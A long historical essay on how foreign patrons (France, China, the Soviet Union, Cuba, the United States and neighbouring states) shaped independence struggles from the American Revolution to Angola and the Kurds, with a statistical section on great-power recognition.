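The timing of independence suggests that Suez did not persuade British ministers to give up their colonies. The two colonies that became independent in 1957, Malaya and the Gold Coast, had target dates before the invasion. Ministers agreed early in 1956 to aim for Malaya's independence by August 1957, and in September 1956, several weeks before the invasion, they fixed the Gold Coast's for 6 March 1957. After Malaya, no British colony became independent until 1960.

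Peden's *Suez and Britain's Decline as a World Power* (2012) compares the British government's policy reviews before and after the crisis. Ministers had begun to reconsider the cost of Britain's role in the world before Nasser nationalized the canal. The Foreign Office, the Colonial Office and the Commonwealth Relations Office were slow to accept that this role had to shrink, and the crisis did little to speed this up. They began to give way in 1959, mainly because the Treasury argued that defence spending was holding back the economy and that Britain's population was growing too slowly to keep up with larger powers.

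Gerold Krozewski, another historian of British policy, thinks Suez mattered because it revealed how fragile the British economy was without American support. Peden answers that the Treasury already knew this, since its officials had warned Macmillan about sterling in August and September 1956. His answer is convincing for the Treasury, but it is less clear that the rest of the Cabinet had understood the warnings before November.

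Ministers did learn not to start a war that the United States opposed. They could still keep colonies, and even send troops abroad, when Washington did not object. *Down But Not Out* (Brock, 2012) argues from American diplomatic papers that Eisenhower's government took the first steps to repair the alliance because it wanted British help in the Middle East. In July 1958 British paratroops flew to Jordan to protect its king, with American support, while American marines landed in Lebanon. Britain kept Aden until 1967 and stayed in the Persian Gulf until 1971.

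Suez could have had a slower effect through the people it brought to power. Eden resigned in January 1957 and Macmillan succeeded him. Within weeks Macmillan asked officials for something like a profit and loss account of each colony, and they replied that the economic gains and losses of leaving would roughly cancel out. In spring 1957 his government also announced that it would phase out conscription, which left fewer soldiers to hold territories that resisted. Macmillan sped up decolonization after the election of October 1959, but by then he was also dealing with unrest in central Africa and a scandal over prisoners whom guards had beaten to death in Kenya.

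France was still less inclined to leave its colonies because of Suez. Its government had joined the attack largely because Nasser was helping the rebels in Algeria. Nasser came out of the crisis with the canal and far more prestige, and he kept helping the rebels.

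## Arms, bases and recognition from foreign patrons

Egypt gave the Algerian rebels modest help. It provided offices in Cairo, time on its radio station and several shiploads of small arms, one of which the French navy captured in October 1956. A subject people could usually find recruits, food and hiding places without foreign help. But few colonies had the industry to make artillery or warships, and no movement could create a safe border to retreat across or make other states treat its leaders as a government. Patrons could provide these things but usually wanted something in return.

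### French money and ships for the American rebels

In May 1776 the French government decided to let Britain's rebellious American colonists buy weapons on credit, according to *Challenging Historical Clichés about the French Participation in the American Revolutionary War* (Dull, 1974). France was still at peace with Britain, so it smuggled the supplies through a front company. *Key to Victory* (Wenger, 2021) describes the muskets and cannon as largely surplus, outdated and often of poor quality. Shipping them often cost France more than the weapons themselves had.

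France then lent the Americans money, and in July 1782 Benjamin Franklin and the French foreign minister, the Count de Vergennes, set out the debt in their *Contract Between his most Christian majesty and the United States of America*. France had lent 18 million livres in 21 payments since February 1778 and had guaranteed a Dutch loan of another 10 million. A livre was about a day's wages for a skilled worker. France forgave the interest on its own loans up to the peace treaty and let the Americans repay the principal over twelve years.

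According to *How was the Revolutionary War paid for?* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2015), European loans covered only about 6 per cent of the war's cost. France spent far more on its own forces. Dull estimates that the war cost France between 1 billion and 1.25 billion livres, roughly forty times what it lent or guaranteed, although this includes fighting in the Caribbean and India.

Much of that money went on ships of the line, the large warships that fought fleet battles. The Americans had none. Dull counted those in service each year:

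| | France | Spain | Netherlands | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1778 | 52 | – | – | 0 | 66 |
| July 1779 | 63 | 58 | – | 0 | 90 |
| April 1781 | 70 | 54 | 13 | 0 | 94 |
| April 1782 | 73 | 54 | 19 | 0 | 94 |

France alone could not match Britain at sea. The Spanish and Dutch fleets won few battles, but they tied down British ships in Europe, so Britain sent too few across the Atlantic in 1781. That September, 24 French ships of the line kept 19 British ones out of Chesapeake Bay. The British army at Yorktown could not escape by sea and surrendered in October to American and French troops. Dull thinks that if Britain had crushed the French navy before Yorktown, it could have blockaded the Americans, and they could have hoped for a compromise at best.

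Vergennes wanted the war to weaken Britain enough that France could deal with it as an equal, and he expected the loss of American trade to do that. In 1772 France had looked on helplessly as Russia, Austria and Prussia each took part of Poland, a French client. France did not fight for love of liberty or, in Dull's view, for revenge over the loss of Canada.

Dull traces France's decision to enter the American war to its dockyards, though historians often credit the American victory at Saratoga in October 1777. The dockyards were short of timber in 1776. The navy bought wood, masts and hemp from Sweden to Albania, and by the summer of 1777 ministers could expect to have enough by the end of the year. If Dull is right, the Americans had little control over when France would join them, and their main task was to survive until it was ready.

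France recognized the United States on 6 February 1778 by signing two treaties with it, as Gonzalez notes in a dissertation on why governments recognize new states. The Americans promised not to make peace with Britain without French consent and to help defend France's Caribbean islands. These terms were light, but by June 1781 the United States was nearly bankrupt and relied heavily on French help. Congress then ordered its peace negotiators to do nothing without French approval.

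John Jay and John Adams suspected Vergennes of plotting to deny the Americans the land west of the Appalachians. *Negotiations for Peace*, a chapter in a history of France's part in the war, finds no such scheme in his conduct or his letters. Dull also concludes that Vergennes did not betray the Americans, but says he would have given up their claim to the land if that had persuaded Spain to make peace. In November 1782 the American negotiators disobeyed their instructions and agreed terms with Britain without first showing them to Vergennes, though the terms would take effect only when France had settled too. Franklin apologized, pointed out that the British would enjoy a quarrel between the allies, and got another 6 million livres from France.

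France gained little from supporting the Americans. British exports to the United States in the five years after the war were about 90 per cent of their level in the five years before it, and by the 1790s they had passed their prewar peak. Debt overwhelmed the French government. Congress declared the United States free of the *Treaty of Alliance* in 1798. The Americans could treat their patron this way because they had their own government and army, and because Britain was willing to make concessions to get them to leave the alliance.

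### Chinese artillery for the Viet Minh

No foreign government recognized Ho Chi Minh's republic for more than four years after he declared independence. Ho wrote repeatedly to President Truman and got no answer. The Soviet Union was little help either because, according to Thomas, it was too preoccupied with dominating Eastern Europe to spend political energy or weapons on movements in Africa and Asia. This bitterly disappointed radicals such as the Trinidadian writer George Padmore, who had held up the Soviet Union as a model for freeing colonies.

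Then the Communists won the Chinese civil war, and their troops reached the Vietnamese border in December 1949. China recognized Ho's government on 18 January 1950, and the Soviet Union followed on 30 January. Stalin left most of the practical help to the Chinese.

Between April and September 1950 China sent the Viet Minh about 14,000 rifles and pistols, 1,700 machine guns and recoilless rifles, 300 bazookas, 150 mortars and 60 artillery pieces. Vietnamese units crossed into southern China to collect weapons and train. A Chinese military mission of about 280 people, including 79 advisers, joined the Viet Minh that summer. In the autumn the Viet Minh destroyed the French columns retreating from the border forts, and France lost roughly 5,000 men. Supplies could then cross much of the border freely.

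The artillery mattered most at Dien Bien Phu, a valley in north-western Vietnam where the French had built a fortified camp around an airstrip. The Viet Minh dragged 24 heavy howitzers into the surrounding hills and dug them in where French gunners could not hit them. The howitzers and Chinese-supplied anti-aircraft guns soon closed the airstrip. China also sent more than 200 trucks and some 60,000 shells for the battle. About 260,000 Vietnamese porters carried food and ammunition to the front, many pushing loaded bicycles. The camp fell on 7 May 1954, after an eight-week siege. Without the guns, the Viet Minh could have surrounded the French but would have struggled to stop them flying in supplies and reinforcements.

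China wanted a friendly government on its southern border instead of French or American troops, and Mao wanted to lead revolution in Asia, so the Chinese advisers brought political methods as well as military tactics. From 1953 the Vietnamese party copied Chinese land reform, in which officials sorted villagers into classes and staged public trials of landlords. One of the first people the party executed was Nguyen Thi Nam, a landowner who had given the Viet Minh money and whose sons served in its army. The Vietnamese leaders also wanted land reform, so China was not solely to blame. They later admitted that the campaign had been full of grave errors.

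The Vietnamese kept more control over military decisions. In January 1954 the Viet Minh commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, called off the quick assault on Dien Bien Phu that he and his Chinese advisers had planned, and prepared a siege instead. The change was Giap's idea according to Vietnamese accounts and the advisers' according to Chinese ones.

China used its influence most openly at the peace conference in Geneva. The Viet Minh wanted a temporary dividing line at the 13th or 14th parallel, which would have left them most of the country. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, pressed them to accept less and to withdraw their troops from Laos and Cambodia. China had just fought the United States in Korea and feared that a longer war would bring American forces to Vietnam. The Soviet Union also wanted a settlement. The line was set at the 17th parallel, and the national elections promised for 1956 never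 took place.

The Viet Minh were tired and also feared American intervention, so they might have compromised anyway. But their two patrons agreed with each other and they had nobody else to turn to, whereas the American rebels had been able to bargain with Britain behind France's back. In 1979, after a war with China, the Vietnamese government publicly accused China of betraying the Vietnamese at Geneva.

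### Algeria's neighbours and the United Nations

The Algerian National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war on 1 November 1954 with a few hundred guns, many of them hunting rifles. In March 1956 France accepted the independence of Morocco and Tunisia, on either side of Algeria. The FLN could now train fighters and store weapons in both countries, and France could not pursue the fighters there without attacking a sovereign state.

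France tried instead to close Algeria's border with Tunisia. By September 1957 it had built the Morice Line, an electric fence with minefields that ran for some 320 kilometres, and about 80,000 soldiers guarded it. The FLN lost perhaps 6,000 men trying to break through in early 1958. After that, few weapons reached the guerrillas inside Algeria, and they grew weaker. The FLN's army outside the country could no longer get in, but it grew to around 30,000 by 1962.

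Tunisian territory was more useful to the FLN's diplomacy. On 8 February 1958 French aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef, killing about seventy people, including schoolchildren. FLN gunners had been firing at French planes from near the village. Tunisia complained to the Security Council, and the United States and Britain stepped in as mediators. In April the French parliament brought down the government, largely for giving way to the mediators. A month later settlers and army officers in Algiers revolted, and the crisis returned Charles de Gaulle to power.

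The FLN also had support at the United Nations. In 1955 Asian and African governments got Algeria onto the General Assembly's agenda by 28 votes to 27. The FLN timed a general strike in Algiers to coincide with the Assembly's debate in early 1957. In December 1958 a resolution recognizing the Algerians' right to independence fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed, and the United States annoyed de Gaulle by abstaining. Two years later the Assembly recognized their right to self-determination by 63 votes to 8. The Assembly could not make France leave, but every year France had to ask its allies for votes that lost them support in Africa and Asia.

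When the FLN announced a provisional government in September 1958, China recognized it within days. The Soviet Union withheld formal recognition until March 1962 because it hoped to draw de Gaulle away from the American alliance. FLN delegations visited Beijing and came home with promises of money and weapons, which they did not hide. Because the FLN had committed itself to neither the Americans nor the Soviets, it could worry both. American officials feared that supporting France would push the Algerians towards the Communists, while Soviet officials feared that China would replace them as the champion of anticolonial movements.

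The FLN had more difficulty with Algeria's neighbours. Tunisia's president, Habib Bourguiba, agreed in 1958 to a pipeline that would carry Algerian oil to the Tunisian coast for French companies, despite the FLN's protests. Morocco claimed part of the Algerian Sahara, and in July 1961 the FLN's provisional government promised King Hassan II to negotiate the border after independence. Independent Algeria kept the land, and the two countries fought a short war over it in October 1963.

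By 1960 the French army had broken up most of the large guerrilla units inside Algeria, but France conceded independence in 1962. Foreign support can't fully explain this, because huge crowds had demonstrated for the FLN in Algiers in December 1960 and French voters were tired of the war. But the FLN's leaders and army were out of reach in Tunis and Morocco, and much of the world already treated its leaders as Algeria's government, so de Gaulle could not use his military success to get a deal with Algerians he liked better.

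The foreign bases also influenced who ruled afterwards. In the summer of 1962 the border army marched into Algeria with its heavy weapons, defeated guerrilla commanders who had spent the war inside the country, and put Ahmed Ben Bella in power. Three years later the army's commander, Houari Boumediene, overthrew him.

### Soviet weapons and Cuban soldiers in Portuguese Africa

The Soviet Union had become much less cautious by 1961, when Angolans rebelled against Portugal. It was competing with China as well as the United States for allies in Africa, and over the following years it armed movements in all three of Portugal's colonies on the African mainland.

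In Portuguese Guinea, the smallest of the three, Amílcar Cabral led a party, the PAIGC, from a base in the neighbouring Republic of Guinea. Cuba sent doctors and artillery instructors from 1966, usually fifty or sixty at a time. Cabral accepted Soviet weapons, but from 1969 he also took food, medicine and school supplies from Sweden, which made it harder for Portugal to portray him as a Soviet puppet. In March 1973 PAIGC fighters began using Soviet shoulder-fired missiles and quickly shot down several aircraft. Pilots then flew much less, although Portuguese garrisons depended on aircraft to bring supplies and evacuate the wounded.

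The PAIGC declared independence that September. In November the General Assembly welcomed the new state by 93 votes to 7, although Portugal still held the capital. The following April, Portuguese officers who saw no way to win the African wars overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon. Soviet and Cuban aid had helped make those wars unwinnable, but Portuguese soldiers made the decision to end them.

In Angola, foreign patrons had more influence over who took power than over whether Portugal left. Three movements were competing to succeed it. The Soviet Union and Cuba favoured the Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA). The United States funded one of the MPLA's rivals, and China sent more than a hundred instructors to Zaire to train it. South Africa backed the third movement. The Soviet Union had suspended its aid to the MPLA while the movement's leaders feuded, and resumed it only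 after the Lisbon coup.

*Decentering the Cold War in Southern Africa* (Reis 2019) shows that Portuguese officers helped the MPLA win by giving it weapons and transferring to it African units that had served Portugal. In August 1975 Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, a leader of the coup, told Fidel Castro that Portugal could not send troops to help the MPLA and urged him to send Cubans. Castro seems to have used such signs of Portuguese approval to try to overcome Soviet doubts. The MPLA's leader, Agostinho Neto, assured his Soviet contact that the Portuguese commanders silently consented, which helped persuade Moscow to supply heavy weapons.

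Portugal left Angola on 11 November 1975, the date it had agreed to in January. By the following spring Cuba had about 36,000 soldiers there, who had used Soviet rocket launchers and tanks to drive back the South African army and the MPLA's rivals.

The Soviet Union wanted allies, as well as harbours and airfields for its forces. Castro wanted to spread revolution and to show that Cuba had its own foreign policy. Their help left Angola with a debt of billions of dollars for Soviet arms and a Cuban garrison that stayed until 1991. Neto nevertheless kept some independence from his patrons. When a pro-Soviet faction tried to overthrow him in May 1977, Cuban troops helped him defeat it. The American company Gulf Oil kept pumping oil in Angola, and its payments supported a government that Washington refused to recognize.

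FRELIMO, the main independence movement in Mozambique, took weapons and training from both China and the Soviet Union, which were bitter rivals. FRELIMO had no serious competitor during the independence war, so each patron had to help it or lose influence there. In Angola, the patrons could back competing movements, and their rivalry fed a civil war that lasted, with interruptions, until 2002.

### What a great power's recognition is worth

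In *Friends in High Places*, Coggins (2011) tested whether foreign politics determine which would-be states succeed. She collected data on independence movements and on great powers' decisions to recognize them between 1931 and 2000. In *How Do States Respond to Secession?*, Coggins (2017) reports that about two thirds of the movements that demanded independence eventually got it.

She used Cox regression, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. For each great power and each movement, it follows the years until the power recognizes the movement, if it ever does. Whenever a recognition occurs, the method compares that pair with the pairs that have waited equally long without one, and estimates which characteristics made the difference. In symbols:

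h(t) = h<sub>0</sub>(t) × exp(β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …)

Here h(t) is the rate of recognition after t years among movements still waiting for it, h<sub>0</sub>(t) is the rate when every characteristic x is zero, and each β measures the effect of one characteristic. The number exp(β) is called a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means the characteristic doubles the rate.

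*Fighting for Statehood*, an undergraduate thesis (Gazmararian 2019), reprints Coggins's ratios. The right-hand column below illustrates how each ratio would change a movement's chance of recognition in a given year if that chance started at 1 per cent.

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | A 1 per cent chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Another great power has already recognized the movement | 30.35 | 26 per cent |
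| The territory is a colony | 8.08 | 8 per cent |
| The movement has won a war against the government | 5.21 | 5 per cent |
| The conflict is one level more violent | 0.62 | 0.6 per cent |
| The great power and the movement's government are both autocracies | 0.35 | 0.35 per cent |

Earlier recognition by another great power has by far the largest effect. Coggins concludes that when the strongest states agree about a movement, their position is decisive, and that events on the ground settle the matter only when those states disagree.

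The figure of 30 probably exaggerates how much one recognition causes the next. When Britain gave up the Gold Coast in March 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union both recognized the new state of Ghana. Britain had agreed to independence, so neither needed the other's example. If great powers respond to the same event at about the same time, the ratio will be high even if they ignore one another.

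Cox regression assumes that each characteristic multiplies the rate by the same amount however long a movement has waited. Gazmararian points out that eight of Coggins's ten variables fail a test of this assumption. When he let the effects change over time, the ratio for earlier recognition still started at about 32 and declined slowly. The ratio for colonies started above 300,000 and fell steeply, which suggests that the data can't provide a precise estimate of it.

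*Continuous Recognition* (Huddleston 2018) measured foreign support on a continuous scale that also includes military aid, economic aid, sanctions and United Nations votes. On this scale, earlier recognition by another great power had no statistically significant effect. Formal recognition tends to come at the end of a long process, so it may be a poor guide to what influences governments in the years before. The FLN had bases in Tunisia and promises from China long before most great powers recognized it.

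Coggins studies secessions, in which part of a state's territory breaks away, and colonial status is only one of her variables. Her results may not apply to colonies, because governments with separatists of their own usually avoid encouraging separatists elsewhere. Gonzalez explains this as fear of setting a precedent. Spain, which had its own American colonies, had that fear in 1779, when it went to war against Britain but refused to recognize the United States. By 1960 most governments had no colonies and could treat colonial rule as a special case, so a colony could find diplomatic support more easily than a breakaway province could. For example, African states that supported Algeria refused to recognize Katanga, a province that had broken away from the newly independent Congo.

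Anticolonial movements also had trouble getting the great powers to agree on recognition, since the colonial ruler was often one of them. France could veto any Security Council resolution on Algeria, which is partly why the FLN's supporters took the matter to the General Assembly. By Coggins's rule, this disagreement should have left the outcome to events on the ground, where France was stronger, but France left anyway. Recognition helped the Algerians mainly by making it harder for France to stay, long before the great powers agreed that Algeria was a state.

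Neighbouring states were sometimes more important patrons than great powers. *Power and Proximity*, a study of six secessionist movements, argues that none can succeed without support from its own region, because neighbours supply practical help and influence what the great powers do. Algeria fits this argument well. Tunisia had a tiny army and no veto at the UN, but by sheltering the FLN and protesting against the French bombing of Sakiet, it drew the United States into a war that France had always called an internal affair.

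## Patrons that propped up empires, replaced them or stayed away

Algeria's neighbours wanted France to leave, but Britain, the outside power with troops in southern Vietnam in September 1945, wanted France to return there.

### British troops in Saigon and Java

To disarm the Japanese, the Allies had divided Vietnam at the 16th parallel, with British and Indian troops in the south and Chinese Nationalist troops in the north. General Douglas Gracey reached Saigon in mid-September, found a committee led by the Viet Minh running the city, and refused to deal with it. He declared martial law and armed about 1,400 French soldiers whom the Japanese had interned. The French soldiers seized the public buildings on the night of 22 September. When the Vietnamese fought back, Gracey used Japanese troops alongside his own until French reinforcements arrived.

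The Chinese commanders in the north did not want to restore French rule, and they let Ho Chi Minh's government carry on. China agreed to leave in February 1946, after France gave up its old privileges in Chinese cities. By then Ho had gained six months to build an army and an administration, time his colleagues in Saigon never got. The Viet Minh also had more rivals in the south, so the occupiers explain only part of the difference between the two regions, though probably a large part.

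According to Tesser's *Rethinking the End of Empire*, British forces acted as proxies for defeated colonial rulers and often knew little about the people they were about to govern. The British government wanted a friendly France in Europe and had its own colonies to recover. It was more hesitant in Indonesia, where the fighting at Surabaya had shown how bloody a reconquest would be. British diplomats pushed the Dutch to negotiate with the republic, but British troops held Java's main ports until November 1946, and the Dutch army landed behind them.

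The United States tried to hide its part. In the autumn of 1945 the State Department ordered American insignia removed from the equipment of British-led troops in Indonesia. The following spring, Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg write, many Dutch soldiers were still wearing US Marine uniforms and driving American jeeps.

### American money for the French war

For the first three years of the war in Indochina, the United States refused to sell France arms for it or to carry French troops there. But American officials knew that Marshall aid was indirectly helping to pay for the war. This account comes from *Aid for France in Indochina, 1950-1954*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of US involvement in Vietnam.

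The policy changed after Mao's army reached the Vietnamese border. On 2 February 1950 France ratified an agreement that made Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia independent "within the French Union", with the former emperor Bao Dai at the head of Vietnam. President Truman approved recognizing the three states the next day, and in May his government announced military aid. By July 1954 the United States had delivered equipment that had originally cost $2.6 billion, including about 360,000 small arms and machine guns, 500 aircraft and two aircraft carriers.

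The United States was financing 78 per cent of the costs of the Indochina War by 1954, according to the Pentagon Papers, but its share over the whole war was lower. UQAM's *Financial Cost of Indochina War, France*, an entry in a Canadian university's historical dictionary, puts the total cost from 1945 to 1955 at 3,000 billion francs and France's share at about 70 per cent. The American deliveries of $2.6 billion fit this estimate, since at the official rate of 350 francs to the dollar they were worth 910 billion francs, or 30 per cent of the total.

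This money bought the United States little influence. American military chiefs wanted France to publish a programme for self-government, build up national armies in the three states and accept checks on its progress. France made declarations but seldom acted on them. It limited American inspectors to a few prearranged visits, and the American military mission in Saigon did little more than take orders for equipment. The French had little reason to cooperate, because the Americans were asking them to fight, follow American advice and then give up the colony if they won.

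To stop its ally at Suez, the United States only had to withhold money. In Indochina it wanted the French to keep fighting, so any threat to cut off aid was hard to believe. The French could threaten to stop fighting and to stay out of the European Defence Community, a planned joint army for Western Europe. Their parliament rejected that plan anyway in August 1954, a month after the war ended.

France would probably have had to negotiate sooner without American help. Chinese aid to the Viet Minh made the battles bigger and more expensive, and French military spending in Indochina rose by 47 per cent between 1950 and 1951. According to UQAM, France could no longer afford the war by 1953.

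### Why Washington chose differently in Indonesia

Until 1948 the United States treated the two colonies much alike. Sukarno and his first prime minister, Sutan Sjahrir, appealed to Truman in late 1945 with no more success than Ho. If anything, the Dutch got more American help than the French. Indonesia was the only European colony with its own place in the Marshall Plan. In October 1947 the Dutch received a $26 million credit for surplus American military goods. The goods were meant for their army in Europe, but the Dutch used the credit to supply their forces in Indonesia. Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg conclude that the Dutch would otherwise have had to make much greater sacrifices to pay for the war.

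On 17 December 1948 George Kennan told the secretary of state that the choice in Indonesia was between "Republican sovereignty or chaos", and that chaos was "an open door to communism". In March 1950 the secretary of defense told Truman that he must support the legal government in Indochina or see communism spread over the rest of mainland South-East Asia. Both men were asking who could keep the Communists out. Indonesia's independence movement had just crushed a Communist revolt at Madiun, so by supporting it the United States could oppose both colonialism and communism. In Vietnam a Communist led the independence movement, so keeping the Communists out meant supporting France. The Pentagon Papers conclude that when the United States had to choose between opposing colonialism and opposing communism, it chose to oppose communism.

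Other differences between the two cases complicate this comparison. France mattered more than the Netherlands to the defence of Europe, and the Communists won in China between the two decisions. Americans also saw conditions in Indonesia first-hand, because the United Nations had sent a committee to mediate there and its American members travelled through republican territory. Charlton Ogburn, a young diplomat on its staff, toured central Java with Sukarno in the spring of 1948. He described villagers as "emaciated, hungry, ragged" and blamed the Dutch blockade. Vietnam had no such committee, and in 1950 American military chiefs wanted to dissuade France from taking the matter to the UN.

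But Ogburn and his colleagues in Java supported the republic months before Madiun, while their superiors in Washington did so fully only afterwards. The republic's anticommunism therefore probably mattered more than American sympathy. As Thomas observes, the two superpowers were less anticolonial in practice than their founding myths suggested. They acted decisively against the European empires when their own interests or reputations were involved, or when they saw a potential client.

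### Portugal's islands

Portugal was a founding member of NATO in 1949, although it was a dictatorship. The treaty didn't oblige Portugal's allies to defend Angola, Mozambique or Portuguese Guinea, which all lie south of the Tropic of Cancer, the treaty's southern limit. Portugal's best asset was Lajes, an airfield in the Azores where American military aircraft refuelled on their way across the Atlantic. The Americans had wanted bases in the islands since the Second World War. In 1943 Kennan, then a diplomat in Lisbon, had assured the dictator, António Salazar, that the United States would respect Portuguese sovereignty in all the colonies.

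President Kennedy tried a different policy. In March 1961, as a revolt began in northern Angola, the United States voted with the Soviet Union in the Security Council for a resolution urging reform there. It also restricted arms for Portugal and gave a little money to Holden Roberto, an Angolan rebel leader. But the agreement on Lajes was due to expire at the end of 1962, and the American military considered the base essential. Salazar let the Americans stay without a new agreement, so that he could ask them to leave at any time. The United States soon went back to abstaining on or opposing resolutions against Portugal.

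Other allies sold Portugal weapons. West Germany supplied jet fighters on the understanding that Portugal would use them only for NATO purposes in Portuguese territory. Portugal sent them to its African colonies, which it said were Portuguese territory. In 1971 President Nixon renewed the agreement on Lajes, offering Portugal a package of more than $400 million in return, mostly in credits. Two years later Portugal was the only West European ally that let American aircraft refuel on their way to supply Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria.

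Portugal paid for most of its African wars itself, and Salazar had resisted American pressure in 1961, so a complete break with Washington might not have made him give up the colonies. But the alliance made it easier for Portugal to keep them.

It also left Americans poorly informed. The Pike Committee, which investigated US intelligence agencies for the House of Representatives in 1975, found that the CIA's small Lisbon office relied on the Portuguese security service for information and learned very little. In November 1973 the American defence attaché reported a petition from 860 army captains but concluded that they did not intend to rebel. Junior officers overthrew the regime five months later. The committee also noted that US support for colonial rulers made it hard to get on with independence movements. When a ruler left, American officials had to look for a rival faction to back,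 often one with weak nationalist credentials.

### New rulers for German and Ottoman lands

In October 1915 Sir Henry McMahon, Britain's high commissioner in Egypt, wrote to Hussein, the Sharif of Mecca, who was considering a revolt against the Ottoman Empire. McMahon promised that Britain would recognize and support Arab independence in most of the territory Hussein had asked for. He excluded a strip of the Syrian coast and any area where Britain could not act without harming French interests, but did not say how far those interests reached.

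In May 1916 Britain and France secretly agreed to divide most of the region into zones of control and influence. Hussein began his revolt in June without knowing the terms. His son Faisal led an Arab army north alongside the British and set up a government in Damascus in October 1918.

France could not easily remove Faisal while British troops stayed in Syria. But Britain withdrew them in late 1919 because it was short of soldiers and wanted France's cooperation in Europe. In March 1920 a Syrian congress declared the country independent with Faisal as king. In April the victors gave France the mandate for Syria and Lebanon, and Britain the mandates for Iraq and Palestine. In July a French army defeated Faisal's much smaller force outside Damascus and drove him into exile. Britain later made him king of Iraq, where it needed a ruler whom Iraqis might accept.

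The League of Nations sorted its mandates into three classes. It put the Arab lands in class A, provisionally recognizing them as independent nations in need of "advice and assistance". Most of Germany's African colonies were in class B, with no promise of early independence. South West Africa and Germany's Pacific islands were in class C, and their new rulers could govern them as part of their own territory. A commission in Geneva questioned the ruling governments about their annual reports but could not inspect the territories or enforce its opinions.

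Iraq became independent in 1932, but South West Africa, now Namibia, did not until 1990 because South Africa refused to give it up. A new ruler could also be worse than the old one. New Zealand occupied German Samoa in 1914, and in November 1918 its officials let a ship carrying influenza dock there without quarantine. The resulting epidemic killed about a fifth of the population.

### Hungary in the weeks of Suez

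Hungary was formally independent, but the Soviet Union kept troops there and had the final say over its leaders. On 23 October 1956 crowds in Budapest demanded free elections and that the troops leave. A new government under Imre Nagy promised both, left the Soviet alliance on 1 November and appealed to the United Nations. Soviet tanks attacked Budapest on 4 November, the day before British and French paratroops landed in Egypt. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the uprising, and some 200,000 fled the country.

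American politicians had talked since 1952 of liberating Eastern Europe. On the day of the Soviet attack, the CIA-funded Radio Free Europe told Hungarians that pressure on Washington to send military help would become irresistible if they held out for a few days. Eisenhower never intended to send military help. In late October he had the American ambassador in Moscow assure Soviet leaders that the United States did not see Hungary as a potential military ally. He wanted to avoid a nuclear war, and American troops could not have reached Hungary without crossing neutral or Communist territory.

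The UN General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave Egypt and Hungary. Britain complied within weeks because it needed dollars. The Soviet Union, which did not depend on American loans or oil, kept its troops in Hungary.

Suez may have hurt the Hungarians. On 30 October the Soviet leadership agreed to negotiate a withdrawal from Hungary. It reversed the decision the next day, as British aircraft began bombing Egypt. Notes of the meeting record Nikita Khrushchev arguing that the West would take a retreat as weakness and would add Hungary to its gains in Egypt. He had other reasons, including fear that the revolt would spread, and he might well have invaded without Suez.

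### The Kurds in 1975

The Kurds of northern Iraq were citizens of an independent state rather than colonial subjects, but they wanted self-government and needed outside help to win it. Mulla Mustafa Barzani had led revolts against Baghdad since 1961. His most important patron was the Shah of Iran, who had a dispute with Iraq over the Shatt al-Arab, the river along their southern border. The United States began backing him too in July 1972, to help keep Iraq's government off balance, according to the US State Department. The United States spent about $16 million over three years.

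The Pike Committee found that this aid was small compared with Iran's, and that Barzani valued it mainly as a guarantee. He distrusted the Shah but trusted the Americans, and he talked of making Kurdistan the fifty-first state. He sent three rugs to Henry Kissinger, who ran Nixon's foreign policy, and later a gold and pearl necklace when Kissinger married.

Neither patron wanted the Kurds to win. In a March 1974 memorandum, the CIA described the benefit of a stalemate that weakened Iraq and called the Kurds "a uniquely useful tool". In October 1973, when Iraq was busy with the war against Israel, Kissinger advised the Kurds not to launch an offensive. The CIA and the Shah had also advised against it, but the committee thought it might have succeeded. Two months after the programme began, the CIA reported that the Shah had apparently offered to let peace return to the region if Iraq gave up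 the existing border treaty, which was an early warning of how the affair might end.

In March 1975, Iraq agreed to move the border to the middle of the river's deepest channel. Iran closed its frontier to the Kurds and told them to expect no more help, and the Iraqi army attacked the day after the two countries signed. "Our hearts bleed", Barzani wrote to Kissinger on 10 March (CIA, 1975). Kissinger replied through Scowcroft and the American ambassador in Tehran, offering admiration and prayers, and one more month's payment if the Shah had no objection (Scowcroft, 1975). He told the ambassador that working "at cross purposes with Iran" would be impossible.

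More than 200,000 refugees crossed into Iran, which later forcibly returned 40,000 of them. When the Pike Committee asked why the United States had not done more for the refugees, a senior official replied that "covert action should not be confused with missionary work".

The historian Bryan Gibson has since defended Kissinger. He told Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, that Kissinger had raised American aid despite the CIA's resistance, arranged a secret $30 million weapons deal with Israel, and tried to persuade Iran to delay its agreement with Iraq. If he is right, the Americans were less cynical than the committee believed, but the Kurds were no safer, because all American aid reached them through Iran and the Shah could end it by closing the border.

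The committee also suspected that Barzani would have been better off without American help, because he might then have accepted limited autonomy from Baghdad. This is hard to judge, because Iraq had promised the Kurds autonomy in 1970 and the two sides had never agreed on whether it would include the oil city of Kirkuk. But Barzani rejected Iraq's last offer in 1974, when he believed that the United States supported him.

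### Why promises to weak clients are cheap to break

Hussein and Barzani each relied on a patron that also wanted something from a stronger state. Once the Ottomans had lost the war, Britain needed France more than it needed Hussein. Only Iraq could give the Shah the border he wanted, and the United States valued Iran far more than the Kurds. A patron in this position compares what it would lose by disappointing each side, and a weak client has little to withhold. Hussein's men had already fought by the time Britain broke its promise, so he could not withhold their help in response.

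A patron that abandons one client may find it harder to recruit the next, but only if others hear about it. Britain did not officially publish McMahon's letters until 1939. Nixon and Kissinger hid the Kurdish programme from most of the State Department. In a March 1975 message to Tehran, Kissinger worried about what Barzani might say after a massacre. In April the CIA's station chief in the region argued that the United States should help the refugees, if only because they would otherwise tell their story to the world. The threat of publicity, almost the only one the Kurds had left, got them one month's funding.

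Patrons can be dependable when their own purpose lasts. Cuba kept soldiers in Angola for more than fifteen years because Castro's reasons for sending them remained. The Shah lost his main reason for helping the Iraqi Kurds as soon as Iraq conceded the border he wanted.

### Independence on the old ruler's terms

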